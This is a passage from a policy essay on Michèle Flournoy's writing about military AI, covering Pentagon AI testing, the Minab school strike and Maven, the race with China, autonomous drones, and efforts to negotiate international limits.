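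That last incentive conflicts with the rest of her argument. An official whose career depends on quick delivery has a reason to accept limited test results, and failures may appear only after the official has moved on. Promotion could also depend on how systems perform in service, but Flournoy doesn't propose this. She does ask for more research on AI safety and security, and for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to expand its work on explainable AI.

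### Better guidance, fewer testers

The Pentagon's written guidance has moved toward what the 2020 report recommended. In February 2025 it issued *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, a guidebook on developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being built. The guidebook treats development as iterative and tells testers to look early for emergent behavior and for problems in how people and machines work together, so that programs avoid "costly rework".

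The guidebook also covers "calibrated trust", which means that operators rely on a system when it is reliable and not otherwise. This is a better goal than simply building trust, since honest testing should sometimes make soldiers trust a system less.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force have a senior champion for AI testing. The idea is similar to Flournoy's coordinating body but limited to one service.

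Meanwhile, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. A year earlier the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had warned that rapidly advancing technologies were the toughest challenge testers faced, according to War on the Rocks (2025).

In 2026, the Pentagon also shortened the time available for evaluation by requiring new commercial models to be deployed within 30 days of release. A separate article in War on the Rocks argues that this defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has documented how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. Flournoy's reasoning is similar. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

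Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, admires the military's testers but says the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he suggests qualifying some people within combat units to test AI, because in wartime there may be no time to send every update to a central facility.

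### The strike on the school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on the first day of the war with Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, more than 120 of them children. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. However, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg.

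The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security considers a lawful target. A fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the school from the base, and satellite images showed public entrances and a painted sports field. But The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the school a military target in the data it passed to Central Command.

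An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unread among systems that didn't share data, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

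Reports disagree about AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that a fixed site like the Minab base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg reported that Palantir's Maven system had recommended the school site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post in a partisan newsletter, says officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review also told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old imagery and staff cuts. In 2025, Hegseth had sharply scaled back the Pentagon office for preventing accidental strikes on civilians (Michigan Public, 2026).

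David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the software could have recommended a mislabeled building and a person could have approved it without checking. Outsiders can't tell how much the software mattered until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

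Better tests of image recognition alone probably wouldn't have saved the school. Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's image recognition accuracy at about 60%, and below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. But the known error at Minab was in a database. The 2020 report's warning about complex systems applies here, because a test of the whole targeting process might have exposed the error. Testers could plant a few dozen out-of-date entries among the targets and count how many reach a strike order when staff work at wartime speed.

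### Adoption after Minab

In March the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) in Foreign Policy in Focus. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies and said that more than 1.3 million people had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil (Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026)).

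Central Command responded to the failure in the AI-assisted campaign partly by using more AI. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it made dozens of changes that let the software flag inconsistent intelligence. It also tightened the review of planned targets. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that by July its team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one.

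Lawmakers objected but did not stop the software. In mid-March Senator Elissa Slotkin announced a bill to require a human decision on when and how autonomous weapons launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained to Hegseth at a hearing that he had not ruled out letting AI make final targeting decisions. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

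Slotkin's bill might not have prevented the strike even if it had been law, because Maven recommends targets and commanders decide whether to strike them. The same is true of the Senate's plan to write the directive's review process into law.

One defense of Flournoy's prediction is that she wrote about an AI application that leads to a very bad decision, and people who blame Minab on old data have no reason to turn against AI. But almost any failure of a large system involves bad data or human error somewhere, so this defense would make the prediction nearly impossible to refute. There is also little public evidence of what troops think of Maven now. Usage figures don't show this, because soldiers use the tools they are told to use.

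A better explanation is that militaries can adopt AI without the trust she considers necessary. Her argument assumes outside checks like those on self-driving cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024. An outside regulator could take the cars off the road, and customers could refuse to ride in them. But the Pentagon buys its own software, orders people to use it, investigates the failures and decides what to publish. The Foreign Policy in Focus article points out that no rule requires it to pause after grave civilian harm. Congress can intervene, but it depends on the department for much of the evidence.

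Fast adoption of this kind doesn't guarantee good use. Soldiers may distrust a tool and work around it, or they may rely on it too heavily, as officials reportedly did before Minab. Testing would help with both problems by showing soldiers when the tool is likely to be wrong. Anyone who wants the weapons to work and civilians to survive therefore has a good reason to test. But Flournoy also hoped to persuade leaders who care mainly about speed, and the aftermath of Minab gives them little reason to fear the ban she predicted.

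## How does she weigh safeguards against competition with China?

Flournoy also argues, to leaders who care mainly about speed, that China will gain if the United States is slow to adopt military AI. She therefore rejects a pause in AI development and calls for faster adoption. Yet she calls racing ahead without precautions unacceptable, and she wants the United States to negotiate limits with China while the two compete. She gives no way to decide how much delay a safeguard is worth. Pentagon policy in 2026 has been much closer to her case for speed than to her case for caution.

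### Why she rejects a pause

In the 2023 essay, Flournoy says American AI progress is impossible to stop because the mathematics is available everywhere, people in many countries know how to build models, and both curiosity and profit drive the work. She adds that stopping would be a mistake even if it were possible, because China is trying to overtake the United States in military AI. If China succeeded, it could fight at a tempo American forces could not match and would be better at attacking US networks and infrastructure.

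The claim that a pause would have been impossible is too strong. Training a leading model takes knowledge and many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Washington already restricts access to these chips to slow China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips in November, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. A government that can do this could also slow its own laboratories for a while. The best-known pause proposal of 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked only that laboratories stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Flournoy doesn't explain why that would have been impossible.

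Her argument about China is stronger, at least against a pause that binds only American companies. It doesn't work against a joint pause, which she doesn't discuss. It is also less relevant to the Pentagon than it seems. By her own account, the United States leads in AI research, but its government struggles to use the results. A pause in training new models would not have stopped the Pentagon from fielding models it could already buy.

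### What the first adopter gains

Flournoy expects "exponential advances" for whichever military first masters the use of AI across its operations. She compares this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. That military would have better information and decide faster, so its enemy would keep reacting to a situation that had already changed. Its networks would hold up better under attack, because AI could reroute data around a jammed link. It could also use AI to control swarms of drones. These were her top priorities two years earlier in *An Interview with the Honorable Michèle Flournoy* (Miklaucic, 2021), where she said the United States should aim to be "dominant" in resilent networks, decision support and the teaming of people with unmanned systems.

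Flournoy offers no evidence that the gains would be exponential, and one of her own examples suggests that being first may matter less than she thinks. In a Foreign Affairs essay on how the US military could lose its edge, she recalls that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany got the most out of it a generation later by combining tanks with mechanized infantry and air support (Flournoy, 2021). She would answer that she means the first military to master AI, not the first to buy it, but that distinction makes buying it quickly less urgent.

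### Taiwan

Flournoy was worried about China before she wrote about AI safeguards. Flournoy (2019) told a House task force that the United States could no longer "rest on our laurels". In *How to Prevent a War in Asia* (Foreign Affairs, June 2020), she argued that a war would most likely begin with a Chinese miscalculation. China had built missiles, jammers and cyber weapons to keep American forces out of East Asia, and its leaders might conclude that a distracted United States would not defend Taiwan. She wrote that they might think twice if the US military could credibly threaten to sink every Chinese warship, submarine and merchant ship in the South China Sea within 72 hours.

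She thought the Pentagon was spending too much on older kinds of weapons to make such threats credible. In her 2021 essay, she warned that the US military could lose its edge within a decade and asked the secretary of defense to announce "big bets", investments of billions of dollars over five years. Her proposed bets included AI that speeds up decisions and fleets of autonomous systems teamed with human operators.

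The 2023 essay applies this to a war over Taiwan. China would fight close to home and could mass its forces, while American units would arrive from far away in smaller numbers. Large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, working alongside crewed ships and aircraft, could "compensate somewhat" for these disadvantages.

In a made-up example, a Chinese warship carries 50 interceptors, each of which destroys its target 90% of the time. If ten crewed aircraft attack, the ship can fire five interceptors at each and will almost certainly destroy them all. If 100 drones attack, it will destroy 45 on average before it runs out of interceptors. The drones don't have to be very capable, and the attacker can accept losing them.

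Getting enough small drones across the Pacific is difficult. They can't fly that far, so ships or aircraft have to carry them into range of Chinese missiles, while China can launch its own from the mainland. The United States also doesn't make very many. In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan put US output at 300,000 to 400,000 drones a year, compared with some 3.5 million that Ukraine assembled in 2025. Replicator, the program Flournoy welcomed, promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds. When the program was three months old, Bajak (2023) had reported "immense technological and personnel challenges" in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

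### How much delay is a safeguard worth?

Flournoy calls the choice a conundrum because she finds the stakes "unacceptably high" whether the United States slows AI down or races ahead carelessly. She wants some regulation, but not heavy-handed regulation. But calling both risks unacceptable doesn't help an official choose between them, for example when testers ask for three more months to test drones that the Pacific commander wants now.

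Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of war over Taiwan is 2% a year, the drones will serve for ten years, and three months of extra tests have a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would make them useless in battle. Skipping the tests avoids a roughly 0.5% chance that war starts during the delay. Running them avoids a nearly 4% chance that war comes at some point and the drones fail. Testing is clearly better under a wide range of figures, because war is unlikely to start during a short delay in peacetime. Once fighting has started, any delay leaves forces without the drones when they need them, so the case for a shorter test is much stronger. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to build test ranges and simulators now, but not to skip tests.

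The balance also depends on what China will do. In 2023 Flournoy wrote that China "may not be bound" by the same ethical constraints, particularly on fully autonomous weapons. She had been blunter in 2021, when she told Miklaucic that the Pentagon had published ethical principles for AI and added, "The Chinese do not have such concerns." She feared that American troops might face uses of AI they had never imagined.

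China's government at least professes such concerns. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes an official Chinese paper from 2021 that warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation from military AI. After the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, China's official summary affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". These statements don't prove restraint, and neither do the Pentagon's principles. China is investing heavily in what it calls "intelligentized warfare", which builds AI into command and targeting. Petraeus and Flanagan report that its military has published doctrine on corrupting an enemy's data and algorithms. That doctrine supports Flournoy's fear of sabotage, but it doesn't show whether China would let a weapon choose its own targets. The Pentagon's own directive permits this after senior review.

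It is hard to judge how far behind China is. Flournoy thought in 2021 that China had already reached parity in several areas of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though he was defending export controls at the time. A lag in chips would hold back the training of large models more than it would hold back the small recognition models that fit on a drone.

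### Will the side that waits for approval lose?

Some advocates of faster autonomy think human approval will become a liability. Petraeus and Flanagan write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose."

They start from jamming in Ukraine, where operators launch drones knowing that they will lose contact within minutes and that onboard software will then carry on with the mission. They expect whole formations of air, ground and sea systems to work this way from launch. Such a force wouldn't need to wait while staff officers prepare options, a commander chooses and a pilot receives the order, so it could exploit openings that close before its enemy can use them.

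Flournoy's first priority for AI in 2021 was keeping sensors, commanders and weapons connected under attack. If that works, a person can go on supervising the weapons. But she also expects China to attack American networks from the first day of a war. When a drone loses its link, it can either turn back or continue without supervision, and she doesn't say which she would want. Human supervision would therefore be hardest to maintain in her Taiwan scenario.

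Petraeus and Flanagan's proposal is less radical than their slogan. They want commanders to set limits in advance on area, time and targets. In their example, a commander lets the machines strike armored vehicles in a defined corridor but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. They also think people should make decisions about escalation. Their position is compatible with the directive and with the limits Flournoy endorses. Their real disagreement is with people who want a human in the loop for every strike.

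Their claim about who will lose is also a forecast. By their own count, thousands of drones can find and strike targets on their own, compared with millions that people steer. The all-robot assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, which they admire, depended on human pilots who watched shared video and timed their moves by hand. They also warn that two autonomous forces could escalate a clash within minutes without any commander intending it. That risk gives the United States a reason to talk to China even if it automates its forces.

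### China as a reason to drop controls

Critics on the other side think Washington is using the rivalry as an excuse. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) argues that the Pentagon presents its campaign against "virtually all" normal controls on new technology as necessary to stay ahead of China. Days after the January memo, Defense Secretary Hegseth launched a strategy with seven "Pace-Setting Projects" meant to bring AI into combat, intelligence and office work within months. Abou-Elias and Hartung complain that the memo gives no real guidance on following the law of war or leaving time for congressional oversight.

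They also doubt that better technology wins wars. Government auditors found that each target destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions, though contractors said after the war that a laser-guided bomb could destroy one target with one shot.

Flournoy's writing addresses part of this criticism. She wrote in 2023 that the national security apparatus "cannot afford to be reckless", and she called for stronger guardrails than the Pentagon had. She uses her tank example to make much the same point about technology as her critics. They disagree with her mainly about how urgent the contest with China is.

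But the criticism does expose a weakness in her argument. An official can accept everything she says about China and ignore her safeguards, as the Pentagon has largely done. Her prediction that distrust would halt adoption was meant to give officials a reason not to ignore them, but adoption did not halt after Minab.

The Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, had earlier criticized her approach to deterrence itself. In *The China conundrum: Deterrence as dominance* (2020), it accused her of making her case "under the guise" of reducing the risk of war. Her 72-hour example gives the charge some support. The law of war generally protects merchant ships that don't contribute to the enemy's military effort, so sinking every merchant ship would be hard to reconcile with the discrimination she later demanded of AI-enabled weapons. Commanders who expect their fleet to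 be sunk within three days also have a reason to shoot first. However, she offered it as an example of a threat, and in the same essay she called for a sustained dialogue with Beijing to prevent miscalculation.

When Miklaucic asked whether China was merely mirroring an American bid for dominance, Flournoy answered that the Chinese state is deeply involved in the economy and doesn't want fair competition. Her answer addressed trade but not the military part of the question.

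Dropping controls may not add much speed, because Hegseth can waive a review faster than he can hire testers or write doctrine. For the 2027 budget the administration requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, a rise of about 24,000% in one year, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). Petraeus and Flanagan called that a potential mistake, because the military has no doctrine for using what it would buy. They note elsewhere that Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise doctrine. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts talent near the top of its list of bottlenecks and also counts testing as a barrier. It recommends putting more technically skilled people in combat units, investing in small specialized firms and abandoning failures quickly.

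### Could anyone enforce the rules she wants?

Flournoy wants limits that bind both the United States and China, to reduce the danger of a race. She wants the United States to discuss AI with China as it discussed nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and to agree on norms with its allies. She argues that countries that share those norms should threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international forums and legal action. She suggests indictments like those the United States brought against five Chinese hackers in 2014, and retaliation that could include military action "in extreme cases".

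A violation would be difficult to prove. Satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but they can't show whether a person approved a drone's strike. An engineer could also change the drone's software the day after an inspection.

The penalties also have problems. The hackers were Chinese military officers, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an indictment mostly limits where they can travel. Broad sanctions would conflict with other American aims. The two countries are discussing tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods, and Bessent says Washington doesn't want to decouple. Military action against a nuclear power could start the war that the rules were meant to prevent. Sanctions on a company that sells forbidden weapons to smaller states look more practical.

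Other governments would also ask whether the penalties apply to the United States. If a strike like the one on the school in Minab broke an agreed norm, Flournoy's proposal would call for legal action against the Americans responsible. The 2021 agreement on AI ethics that she calls a valuable first step is an awkward precedent. It came from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which then included China but not the United States.

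The talks Flournoy wanted have begun. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term the White House now prefers to AI, and to a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan classes these as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because neither comes with verification or enforcement. Flournoy's examples in 2021, the Cold War hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea, were also mostly ways to avoid misunderstandings. She complained then that China had not seriously engaged on anything similar.

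After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent gave two versions of a further understanding on military AI. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is far weaker, because a general who orders thousands of autonomous munitions into battle has satisfied it, whatever targets the munitions then select.

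Wider negotiations have moved slowly. In July, while global rules stalled, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged Washington and Beijing to talk about AI warfare (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). By the midpoint of a UN arms conference in Geneva in November, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the conference agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.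 Flournoy's penalties depend on a rule that states have accepted, and on this schedule there may not be one until late 2028.
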